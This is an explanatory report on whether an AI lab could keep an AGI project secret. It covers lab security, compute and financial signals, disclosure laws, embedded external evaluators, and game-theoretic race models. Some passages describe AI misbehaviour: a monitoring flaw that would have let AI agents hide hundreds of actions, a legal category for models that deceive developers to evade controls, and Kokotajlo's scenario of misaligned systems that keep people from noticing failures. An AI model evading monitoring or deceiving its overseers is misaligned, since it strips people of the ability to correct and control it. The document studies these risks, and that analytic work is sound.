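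CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* describes the prosecutors' memorandum arguing that the engineer should stay in custody. Prosecutors alleged that he had modified the recorder so that no data passed between it and the television, and had encrypted the recordings on its memory card. Executives often discussed unpublished research and technical progress in the room, and met government officials there around the time the recorder was in place. Access logs and network monitoring are poor defences against a microphone that stores its recordings locally. Conjecture's rule about sharing secrets aloud keeps them off systems that hackers could reach, but makes such a device more useful.

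A background check might not have stopped him either. He had no criminal record, had been a permanent resident since 2020, earned $385,000 a year and received $2.2 million in shares when he joined in July 2025. Prosecutors said a member of the Saudi royal family had repeatedly urged him to join an AI project in Saudi Arabia, and that he agreed but wouldn't leave until his shares vested. If that is true, the shares gave him a reason to stay, with access to the company's secrets, after he had decided to leave.

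The case looked more like espionage in October than a month later. The FBI's director had said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. In November, according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*, prosecutors told the court they weren't aware of any evidence that Alfozan had engaged in espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. They also said they had found trade-secret material on his computer and 540 recordings on one device, dozens of which allegedly captured meetings at OpenAI. The judge ordered his release on a $1 million bond, and his trial is due to begin on 20 January. OpenAI says it has no indication that he improperly accessed or took weights, source code or customer data.

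### Security against a state

Aschenbrenner was worried about foreign spies before he left OpenAI. In 2023 he wrote an internal memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", and shared it with some board members after the intrusion into the company's forum. In Situational Awareness he argued that American labs were handing the secrets of AGI to China. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs had access to the most important secrets, with almost no vetting or siloing.

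He thinks methods need protection years before weights do. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon have been out of date, but in 2024 the labs were already developing the techniques that AGI would need. By his estimate, better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given result about threefold each year, so four years of stolen methods would be worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in computing power. Weights become critical once a model can do AI research. China could then steal them, start its own intelligence explosion and wipe out the American lead, including any time the leader might have used to make its systems safe.

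Aschenbrenner predicted that within 12 to 24 months the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China. That period ended in mid-2026, and the public can't tell whether he was right. A successful theft might leave no public trace, and DeepSeek's reasoning model, the most striking Chinese advance of the period, has plausible explanations other than leaked research. The 2026 break-ins support his low opinion of OpenAI's security but don't show that China took advantage of it.

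He recommends a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute, for a detailed account of what better protection of model weights would involve. The report defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
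| 3 | A criminal syndicate or a malicious insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state's standard operation | 100 people, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

RAND concluded that no lab could yet reach level 5, and that getting there would take years of development and help from national security agencies. The lab would need completely isolated networks for training and research, strict physical limits on the data leaving them, and new hardware that could run a model without exposing its weights. Aschenbrenner adds that researchers would have to work in secure rooms like those used for classified documents, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave. The machines that run the finished model would need the same protection as those that train it.

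Nobody has published an independent audit of the labs against this scale. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that Google DeepMind, which perhaps had the best security of the labs, had admitted to being at level 0 on its own scale of 0 to 4. DeepMind later adopted RAND's levels and recommended level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. By RAND's definition, level 4 might not stop a state's top-priority operation. In AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional leading lab is at level 2 in early 2026 and working towards level 3, based on the forecasters' judgement of what was typical rather than on a measurement.

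Hacktron's team of three researchers was far smaller than that of a level 3 attacker on RAND's scale. However, the researchers reached code and internal systems, while RAND's levels apply to model weights. No outsider is publicly known to have stolen weights from inside a frontier lab's own systems.

According to a security expert whom Aschenbrenner cites, even if a lab rushed to improve its security, China could probably still steal an AGI's weights by making the theft its highest priority. He concludes that only a government project could reduce the risk to below 10%. If so, a lab would need its own government's help to keep AGI from China, so it couldn't keep the project secret from both.

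### Speed against security

Siloing hinders research even when no one is trying to steal anything. According to Conjecture's policy, sharing lets leaders see whether people are doing useful work, stops two teams from duplicating a project, and gives researchers more colleagues to ask for help. The company reckons that 99% of ideas aren't solutions and are valuable only when shared.

The formula for leaks also applies to mistakes. Suppose a safety test contains an error, and each person who looks at the results has a 5% chance of noticing it. Ten people have a 40% chance of catching it, and a hundred have a 99% chance. At three leaks per thousand insiders a year, the chance that someone leaks within six months rises from about 1.5% with ten people to 14% with a hundred. A lab that keeps the smaller group gains some secrecy but is much more likely to miss the error. Adding a few people who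 are good at finding such mistakes would help, if the lab knows which mistakes to look for.

Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, doubts that leaders under competitive pressure will accept delays for security. He wrote on X that "it is more important to them to move fast than to be secure", even from America's greatest adversaries. Frenkel and colleagues report, for example, that before the Hugging Face attack two employees emailed executives to say that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time.

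OpenAI's spokeswoman, Elana Widmann, said the company invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". OpenAI also took a quarter of its production engineers off other work and moved them to security. That counts against DePue's claim, but OpenAI did so only after the Hugging Face attack embarrassed it. A lab with a hidden project might never face such public pressure.

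Aschenbrenner would address the problem of speed by having all the labs slow down together. He argues that a 10% slowdown could hurt one lab competing with others, but that the country would do better to keep 90% of its pace than to have everything stolen. For a single lab hiding AGI, such a delay would barely affect the risk of a leak. It would add about three weeks to a six-month project, while cutting insiders from 1,000 to 50 would reduce the person-months of exposure by about 95%. The lab's leaders might still refuse the delay if they thought a rival was three weeks behind.

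### Testing against a serious attacker

Independent testers with the skills of a state intelligence service could show how much of this security works. The lab could give them two targets: a decoy file as large as a real model's weights, and an invented research finding known only to a small team. The testers would record how long each took to obtain, how many people they needed and whether the lab noticed. They should be allowed to approach employees, with legal safeguards, since a test limited to hacking would not show how well the lab resists recruiters and hidden microphones.

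Cathedral's planned work with OpenAI is a start, but its researchers will use OpenAI's models alongside OpenAI's teams, and OpenAI has not committed to publishing the results. A better arrangement would let the testers publish the date and the RAND level the lab reached, while keeping the flaws they found private until the lab fixed them.

If the test attack failed, that would be weak evidence of safety, because no test is likely to involve the thousand people and billion dollars that a state could commit. A successful attack would be much more informative. If ten testers could take the decoy weights within a few months, a state that knew what to look for could probably take the real ones. If the testers got only the invented finding, the lab could reasonably hope to keep its model, but not the method behind it, from foreign spies for a while.

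## What outsiders could see without a leak

Even if no one leaked or stole its secrets, a lab hiding AGI would still need buildings, electricity and money, and would have to report to regulators. Outsiders can use these to learn how big the lab is and what it spends, but it is much harder to find out what its computers are doing.

### Data centres and power

Large AI data centres are hard to miss. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions* includes a satellite picture of Stargate, the data-centre project OpenAI is building with partners, with a rectangle the size of a football field in one corner for scale. Epoch AI combines pictures like this with building permits and company announcements. It looks especially at cooling equipment, because nearly all the electricity chips use turns into heat. An analyst who counts the cooling units can estimate how much power a site uses, and from that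 roughly how many chips it holds.

A satellite picture doesn't show whether a data centre's chips are serving customers or the lab itself. According to the forum post, data centres serving weak models to customers look very similar to those running powerful AI agents inside a company. In both cases, the chips are running a finished model, so agents doing secret research would use power much as a customer's chatbot does. Training is a little easier to recognise, because thousands of chips work in step and their power use rises and falls together, which an electricity company might notice. But everyone expects a lab to train models, so this wouldn't by itself reveal a secret project.

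Labs also rent much of their computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that Anthropic agreed to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, by 2029. Mowshowitz also reports commitments of $111 billion to Google and $31 billion to Microsoft. These totals are public, but an analyst would have to guess which parts of which buildings Anthropic uses. The providers know, and two of them, Google and SpaceXAI, also compete with Anthropic. They could notice a sudden change in Anthropic's usage before the public did.

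### Comparing capacity with public use

According to the forum post, it would be very hard for an outsider to add up a lab's computing power and notice that it has far more than its public models need.

Suppose satellite pictures suggest a lab's data centres can draw 1,000 megawatts. If a fifth of that goes to cooling and other overheads, 800 megawatts remain for the computers. At 1.6 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the surrounding equipment, the lab has 500,000 chips. Suppose also that its public products generate 200 million tokens, or fragments of text, every second, which is about 17 trillion a day. The number of chips needed to serve customers then depends on how many tokens each chip produces.

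| Tokens per chip per second | Chips serving customers | Chips left over |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400,000 | 100,000 |
| 2,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| 5,000 | 40,000 | 460,000 |

The analyst doesn't know which row is right, because a chip's output depends on the model's size and on how many requests the lab processes together, and labs rarely publish either. If the estimate of total capacity is also wrong by 20%, the answer changes by another 100,000 chips.

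A lab could make the comparison even less useful by selling a smaller model trained to imitate its best one, a technique called distillation, as the forum post suggests. In the example, a switch from 500 to 2,000 tokens per chip would free 300,000 chips for secret work. Customers might notice faster answers but would probably take this for an ordinary improvement.

Even an accurate count of the spare chips wouldn't prove much, because labs normally use a great deal of computing power for research. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which only about $2 billion went on running models for users. Most of the rest paid for experiments and other research, not the final training of released models. A research budget like that could include a hidden project without looking unusual.

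A sudden change in the number of spare chips would be more informative than the total. If the number doubled in two months and no new model followed, an analyst would have reason to ask why. The lab could easily answer. Anthropic, for example, has published that about 6% of its research computing went to safety work in one week of July (Wang and Soni, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*). It could presumably also calculate how much of its computing power serves customers.

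### Paying for a hidden project

Secrecy makes it harder to raise money, since investors like to see growing sales and a famous product. The forum post roughly guesses that an intelligence explosion could cost from $70 million to $2 trillion, with a middle estimate of $10 billion to $100 billion. Private investors have paid for projects of that size. The Channel Tunnel cost about $21 billion in today's money, and the Gorgon gas project in Australia cost about $54 billion.

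Anthropic already has more than this. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June 2026 and held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Once SpaceXAI delivers all the promised capacity, Anthropic expects to pay it about $3.1 billion a month. Six months at that rate would cost about $18.6 billion, or 14% of Anthropic's reserves, so it could pay for a six-month project without raising more money.

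It couldn't do so indefinitely, because its computing commitments total roughly $800 billion by Mowshowitz's estimate. According to the forum post, a lab could get around this by continuing to sell weaker models, or by giving a few very profitable industries, such as quantitative finance, limited access to better ones. Anthropic's prospectus suggests that this would get harder with time. In it, the company said that new models drive its revenue and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier.

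Anthropic's results for the third quarter of 2026 give some idea of how quickly customers react when a lab's models fall behind. Its revenue grew by 45% that quarter, to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz considers that slow for the company and thinks it was because Anthropic's models had fallen behind OpenAI's for practical work. If 45% is slow growth for Anthropic, it could probably hold back its best model for six months and still pay its bills. That would be riskier if a competitor released something much stronger in the meantime.

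### What a listed company must tell investors

On 1 June, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially sent a draft prospectus to the SEC. Reuters had reviewed a draft by late September. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October, and the shares began trading on 19 November.

Anthropic devoted 93 pages of its IPO filing to risks. In the earlier draft, it said that models sometimes develop unexpected capabilities during training, and that it might not discover these until after the models had been deployed and had caused a serious incident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes a warning that AI systems helping to build their successors could pass on flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate". Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*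 reports that Anthropic also said AI might progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models".

These are warnings about what might happen. An investor could read the same words whether or not Anthropic had already built AGI.

American securities law doesn't require a company to reveal every important fact immediately. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court wrote that "silence, absent a duty to disclose, is not misleading". When a company sells shares, its registration statement must include whatever is "necessary to make the statements therein not misleading". Once listed, the company must also report certain events within four business days. These include a cyberattack that the company judges to be material, meaning important to investors, but not a scientific breakthrough. A listed lab might therefore have to disclose that a hidden model's weights were stolen,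 even if it had not been required to disclose that the model existed.

Misleading statements carry more legal risk than silence. In 2021, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled in a case against Google's parent company that a company can mislead investors by warning that something could happen when it already has. A lab whose systems had become too advanced for it to test might break the law by telling investors only that this could happen one day.

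But someone has to sue, and shareholders usually sue after bad news lowers the share price. News of AGI might well raise it. Those with a complaint would then be people who had sold too cheaply, and they would have to show that the company had misled them, not just that it had kept quiet. Anthropic's shareholders would also struggle to force an answer by voting, because a special share held by its founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters.

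Insider-trading rules could expose a project in a smaller way. Employees who know an important secret mustn't trade on it, so a lab would have to stop its AGI team from selling their shares. If 50 researchers suddenly couldn't sell, colleagues who still could would wonder why. The lab could avoid this by stopping everyone from selling, but then thousands of employees would want an explanation.

### Proofs from models nobody can use

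Labs sometimes show outsiders what their hidden models can do. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from the unreleased model behind its claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs might contain errors.

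On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, claimed on his website that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*, he released the proof only as about 175,000 files of Lean code and didn't say which version of Claude he had used. Mills reported four days later that he had used an unreleased version.

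The proof is probably right, but mathematicians haven't formally accepted it. Eisenstadt and Metz report in *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis* that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran the check on his own computer and saw at least three more successful checks by other professionals. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard said he was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was correct, according to Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem*. People still have to check that the code states the hypothesis properly and relies on no hidden assumptions. On the day of the announcement, the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof, still listed the problem as unsolved. Its rules require publication, general acceptance and a wait of at least two years.

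OpenAI evidently wanted people to see its results. A famous proof impresses customers, recruits and investors, and the company can publish it without explaining how it trained the model. Rivalry can also lead a lab to publish a result sooner. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), OpenAI said it had started working on the Navier–Stokes problem after hearing that other researchers were close to solving it.

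At Anthropic, the push to publish came from an employee, Alpöge, who messaged Dario Amodei on a Sunday night to ask about announcing the proof. He posted it that Friday without the company's involvement. ETV Bharat reports that he suggested he had waited until the shares were trading, so the share sale seems to have delayed the news by a few days instead of forcing its release. He wrote that he "just could not live if I waited even longer". A lab that wanted to keep a result secret for six months would have to expect some of its researchers to feel that way about their best work.

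These cases are good evidence that the two labs weren't hiding everything they had. They don't show what a lab would do with a system whose main strength was AI research. The lab could publish the system's proofs and keep its AI research secret, since it chooses which results to release and when.

Even an honest announcement can soon be out of date. According to Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Anthropic said in August that an unreleased Claude had improved on a known result related to the Riemann hypothesis but had not proved the hypothesis itself. The company didn't expect Claude's methods to lead to a proof. Three months later, one of its mathematicians presented a proof.

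### What labs must report to governments

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model when it deploys the model. The act defines deploying as making a model "available to a third party", so a model that stays inside the company needs no public report. Large developers instead send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of "any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", either quarterly or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

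These summaries cover a system's dangers rather than its abilities. A lab could report that it had assessed an internal system and found the risk of catastrophe low, without disclosing that the system matched human experts at all cognitive work. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but officials would need to know about the system to recognise that a statement was misleading.

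The state also requires developers to report a critical safety incident "within 15 days of discovering" it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The rule covers internal models, and one reportable incident is when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to evade its controls outside a test, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A hidden AGI that behaved well would not trigger this duty.

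New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's approach but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The European Union comes closest to setting a deadline for disclosing the model itself. Under Article 52 of its AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after a general-purpose model meets the test for systemic risk or the company learns that it will. The law presumes that a model meets the test if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a threshold that frontier models exceed. A lab planning to sell such a model in Europe would therefore have to tell the Commission about it before release.

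The EU's AI Act might not apply to a model that a lab planned to keep to itself. Recital 97, part of the act's introductory text, excludes models used for "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, provided they don't affect people's rights. Recitals guide judges but, unlike articles, don't bind them. A lab could rely on this recital if its hidden model did only research, but its case would be weaker if the model also produced the training data for a product on sale in Europe.

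| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who learns | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, internal use | The calendar | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Office of Emergency Services | Nothing |
| California, incidents | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | Anonymised annual totals from 2027 |
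| New York, incidents | A safety incident | 72 hours | Department of Financial Services | The office's annual reports |
| European Union | A model meeting the systemic-risk test | Two weeks | European Commission | A list of models, without trade secrets |

Governments can learn more when something goes wrong. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A state that sues a company can demand its internal documents, so an accident can lead officials to a project that no routine report had mentioned, if they hear about the accident.

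### Examiners inside the labs

Outside examiners can learn things that satellite images and filings don't show, if the lab gives them access. In early 2026, METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, so it knew more than the public did about the four companies' unreleased models. But a lab that wanted to deceive examiners could present its second-best model as its best.

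Anthropic went further in October. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. They can publish their findings without prior approval, though Anthropic can ask them to leave out certain kinds of information only, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may say publicly what kind of information it has removed and whether it agrees with the decision.

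These terms protect Anthropic's designs from its rivals, but make it hard for the company to hide how strong a model is once METR knows. In its November report, for example, METR told the public about three models that Anthropic hadn't released.

However, a METR examiner with an ordinary employee's access might not find a siloed project, because ordinary employees wouldn't know about it. Examiners would have a better chance if they could see how the company divides its computing power among all its projects and ask about any large unexplained share.

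Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to regulators stationing inspectors in the largest banks. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic because the company invited it. Withdrawing the invitation would be awkward for Anthropic, but a lab that had just built AGI might accept the embarrassment.

OpenAI has given examiners less freedom. In a pilot from 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, who worked under escort on devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports the flaws they found, including one that AI agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The two groups couldn't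 independently disclose what it had removed.

In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised independent examiners "employee-like access". On 16 November, the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, explains how the terms differ. METR will look for bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Apollo will have six people at the company for four months and can publish two reports, but it can't use information from employees unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't tell the public its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally.

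That last condition matters most for secrecy, because Transluce could examine a hidden model, learn how good it was and be unable to tell anyone outside.

None of the four examiners can read OpenAI's Slack, according to Sydney Von Arx, the founder of an AI safety research group, quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee could therefore tell Apollo about a hidden project only with OpenAI's knowledge. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that examiners can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

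Examiners also need time. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood's investigators had six days on site to study the Hugging Face attack and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Greenblatt, one of the investigators, wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". A lab could give examiners everything they asked for and still face little risk of exposure if they couldn't read it all.

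### A deadline for reporting capabilities

Outsiders' chance of finding out in time depends largely on whether a lab must tell a regulator or examiner about a new capability within a fixed period. In November 2026, none of the three laws required that for a model used only in research. President Biden's 2023 order on AI came closer. It required companies to tell the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, their largest models, and to share safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

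California's quarterly summaries are a poor substitute. If a system reaches the level of human experts the day after a lab sends its summary, the next one isn't due for three months, which is half of a six-month project. The lab could also leave the ability out of its summary without saying anything false.

If a reporting deadline began only when a lab discovered a capability, the lab could avoid having to report it by not testing for it. The rule would work better if it also set how often the lab had to test. If a lab had to test its best internal model every 30 days and report the result within 14 days, a new ability that the test could detect would stay hidden from the regulator for at most 44 days.

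Labs already collect some of the evidence that such a rule would need. For its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic monitored its own research for signs of acceleration and surveyed staff about how they used its models, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In its review of the report, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, so outsiders have reason to want to see the evidence for themselves.

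A lab could still break the rule, and to catch it, an examiner would need to see how the lab used its computing power. The regulator could also keep what it learned confidential, as California does now, and then the public would know nothing even if the lab obeyed the law.

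## Whether secrecy would make an AGI project safer

Requiring labs to report what their internal models can do would help only if secrecy makes an AGI project more dangerous. People who fear the same catastrophe disagree about whether it does. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI-risk theorist who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks a project that isn't tightly closed would probably end in disaster. Kokotajlo used to think openness was the greater danger, but now thinks secrecy is.

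### A year in which a leak could be fatal

Yudkowsky set out his case for secrecy in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, which he wrote in 2017 and his institute published in 2022. In the scenario he considers most likely, a lab has an AGI for at least a year before it can safely use it to stop other people from building a dangerous one. The lab limits what the system can do during that time. Anyone else who got the code could remove the limits, run the system at full power and destroy the world.

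If several governments stole the code, Yudkowsky expects that each would fear the others and that at least one would get the safety questions wrong. He also worries about leaked ideas, because he estimates that another team with the careful project's main insights could build an uncontrollable AGI with 10% of the labour and in less time. If the careful project took 1,000 person-years, a careless team of 200 could finish in six months, well within the dangerous year. The 10% figure is a guess for which he gives no calculation.

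Yudkowsky wants the careful project to be at least a year ahead, and calls two years adequate. Rivals matched OpenAI's first reasoning model within months of its release, so a lab would have to keep its methods much more private than OpenAI did to hold such a lead.

Yudkowsky thinks the project would need not only secrecy but also trustworthy leaders, a commitment to the common good, and people who understand how hard it is to align an AI system, or make it reliably do what people intend. Whoever controlled the first AGI would have a veto over how anyone used such systems afterwards. He thinks that if those people denied rights to almost all thinking beings, the result could be worse than extinction.

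### Closure and opsec

Yudkowsky uses "closure" for an organisation's ability to keep research inside a trusted group instead of releasing it by default. "Opsec" (operational security) is the organisation's ability to stop outsiders from taking that research. He describes several grades of each.

| Grade | Closure | Opsec |
|---|---|---|
| Token | Staff accept that some colleagues want secrecy, but choosing not to publish has a personal cost | Strangers can't wander through the building |
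| Improving | People who understand the need for secrecy work in a silo that the leaders support | The lab encrypts its files, and silo members sign confidentiality agreements |
| Adequate | Everyone on the project understands and agrees with closure, and people learn only what they need | A major government can't steal the work unnoticed without an unusual effort; staff pass government-style screening, and the AGI runs on isolated, guarded machines |
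| Excellent | None given | Military-grade protection |

He thinks a lab would probably make matters worse by seeking military-grade protection, because any organisation powerful enough to provide it might not be trustworthy with control over the lab.

Adequate closure requires everyone on the project to agree with it, and the frontier labs of 2026 were far from that. Employees described internal debates to a reporter, so evidently not all of them accepted that those debates should stay private. A lab could pick a small team who agree, but people change their minds when leaders overrule them. Yudkowsky warns that when two projects merge, the result is only as closed as the less closed of the two, so a lab that added a second team halfway through could lose the benefit of having chosen the first carefully.

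Staff may also agree to only part of the secrecy. A researcher could be willing to keep the system's design secret for life and still think the public should know the system exists.

Conjecture, the London company that limits who knows about each project, published a formal policy for keeping research secret. The policy covers only discoveries that could speed up progress towards AGI, and explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo both gave feedback on the post containing the policy.

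Under the policy, anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the default answer is yes. Expanding access from a list of named people to a wider trusted group requires agreement from every project member and from a coordinator who knows all the company's secrets. Publication requires agreement from every member and from a strong majority of trusted outsiders. Any one member can therefore block the release of a result.

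Conjecture's chief executive, as coordinator, can veto new members of a secret project and decides whether a leak was deliberate. Anyone who leaks deliberately loses their job, including senior leaders. If the chief executive is the suspect, a named deputy judges the case. Conjecture admits that the system relies heavily on trust in its leaders. That may work in a company of about 30 people who know one another. In a lab with an AGI, the same arrangement would let one person see the whole project and strongly influence who else could see it.

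### A few dozen judges

In his essay for AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo objects that too few people would check a secret system. A few dozen specialists would study whether it was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. He imagines researchers proposing to retrain the system so that people could follow its thinking. Retraining would take time and money, weaken the system, and perhaps not work. Leaders in a hurry could easily refuse, and no outsider would know about the decision.

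Kokotajlo divides alignment failures by whether they lead the system to stop people from noticing and fixing them. A lab can survive many failures that don't have this effect. But once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide access to their computers, a single failure that does could be catastrophic. Kokotajlo expects a hurried, largely automated project to produce at least a few failures of this second kind. He thinks the most likely result is a misaligned system that its owners believe is safe, partly because they wouldn't want to believe they had been reckless.

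More reviewers would be more likely to catch such a failure, but the extra ones would add almost nothing if everyone ran the same tests. Yudkowsky also believes that people with only ordinary caution can't recognise the deeper caution that alignment needs, so even a large crowd might miss the problem.

Kokotajlo's other objection is that even if the system worked perfectly, the few people in charge could use it to take over the American government, and later the world. They might also misuse it in less dramatic ways. For example, if they feared that sharing power would lead to a trial over risks they had taken earlier, they could ask their AI systems how to avoid the trial.

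### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo once thought that openness would set off an intense race, which someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks much of that race is happening anyway. He expects rivals to move about as fast as they can, and the Chinese government to find out, whether or not a lab announces its milestones, so he thinks a lab gains little by hiding its progress from the public.

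He also thinks he oversimplified the choice. He had pictured openness as giving away the weights and code, and had overlooked that a lab could tell people what a system can do while guarding the system itself. He had hoped to prevent abuses of power by making sure that good people got AGI first, but now expects that even good people would be tempted. He says he isn't confident in any of this.

A commenter objected that American companies probably don't spy on one another as thoroughly as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project, so disclosure could give them information they wouldn't otherwise get. Published scores would point rivals and the makers of open models towards research that worked, and help them justify huge investments. If outsiders could use the model, rivals might also train their own models on its answers.

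The reply was that safety depends on whether American labs would spend more on safety measures if their rivals were further behind. People in the industry and investors probably already know roughly what is happening, while the public can dismiss it as hype. The commenter had some sympathy with this, but suggested that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones and not the other way, which a rule that applied equally to all labs couldn't achieve.

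*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that rivals' effort is not fixed, because when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too. If so, announcing a project could push rivals to race harder, but so could a secret project that a foreign intelligence service discovered. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that competition will also make developers more secretive and so weaken public debate about the risks.

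### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how knowledge of rivals' abilities could increase the danger. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. That AGI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

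A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own level of safety.

If two teams have e = 1 and μ = 2, and neither knows anyone's capability, including its own, each has an even chance of winning. Giving up a little safety would improve a team's chance of winning, but the gain would be no greater than the loss from a higher risk of disaster. Both teams therefore choose complete safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

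If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks to compensate. In equilibrium, a team with capability c chooses a safety level of c/2. The stronger of the two teams wins, and its capability averages 4/3, so its safety averages 2/3 and the risk of disaster is 33%.

If both teams know both capabilities, the leader has to be fast enough that the other team won't try to overtake it by dropping precautions. The leader's safety level therefore equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 42%.

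The second row of the table applies the same formulas to teams that dislike each other less, in a race where capability matters less and risk-taking matters more.

| Two teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Both know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A lab with a hidden AGI would know at least roughly how capable it was, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. Even in this simple model, secrecy isn't always safer. It cuts the risk from 42% to 33% in the first race but raises it from 42% to 56% in the second.

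The results depend on several strong assumptions. In the model, the team with the higher score always wins, and only the winner's precautions matter. Each team chooses its precautions once and can't change them later. Knowing that a rival is strong doesn't help a team copy its methods. The teams also know exactly how much safety their precautions provide, whereas Kokotajlo's main worry is that the people running a secret project would be wrong about that. Armstrong and colleagues themselves note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build trust and reach agreements.

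### When it helps to know how strong a rival is

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, drop the assumption that the better team always wins. They write each team's score as k and give team 1 the following probability of winning:

e^(m·k₁) / (e^(m·k₁) + e^(m·k₂)).

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718, and m measures how decisive a small lead is. If team 1 leads by 0.5, it has a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 99% chance when m is 10. When m is lower, luck matters more, so a team gains less by cutting corners.

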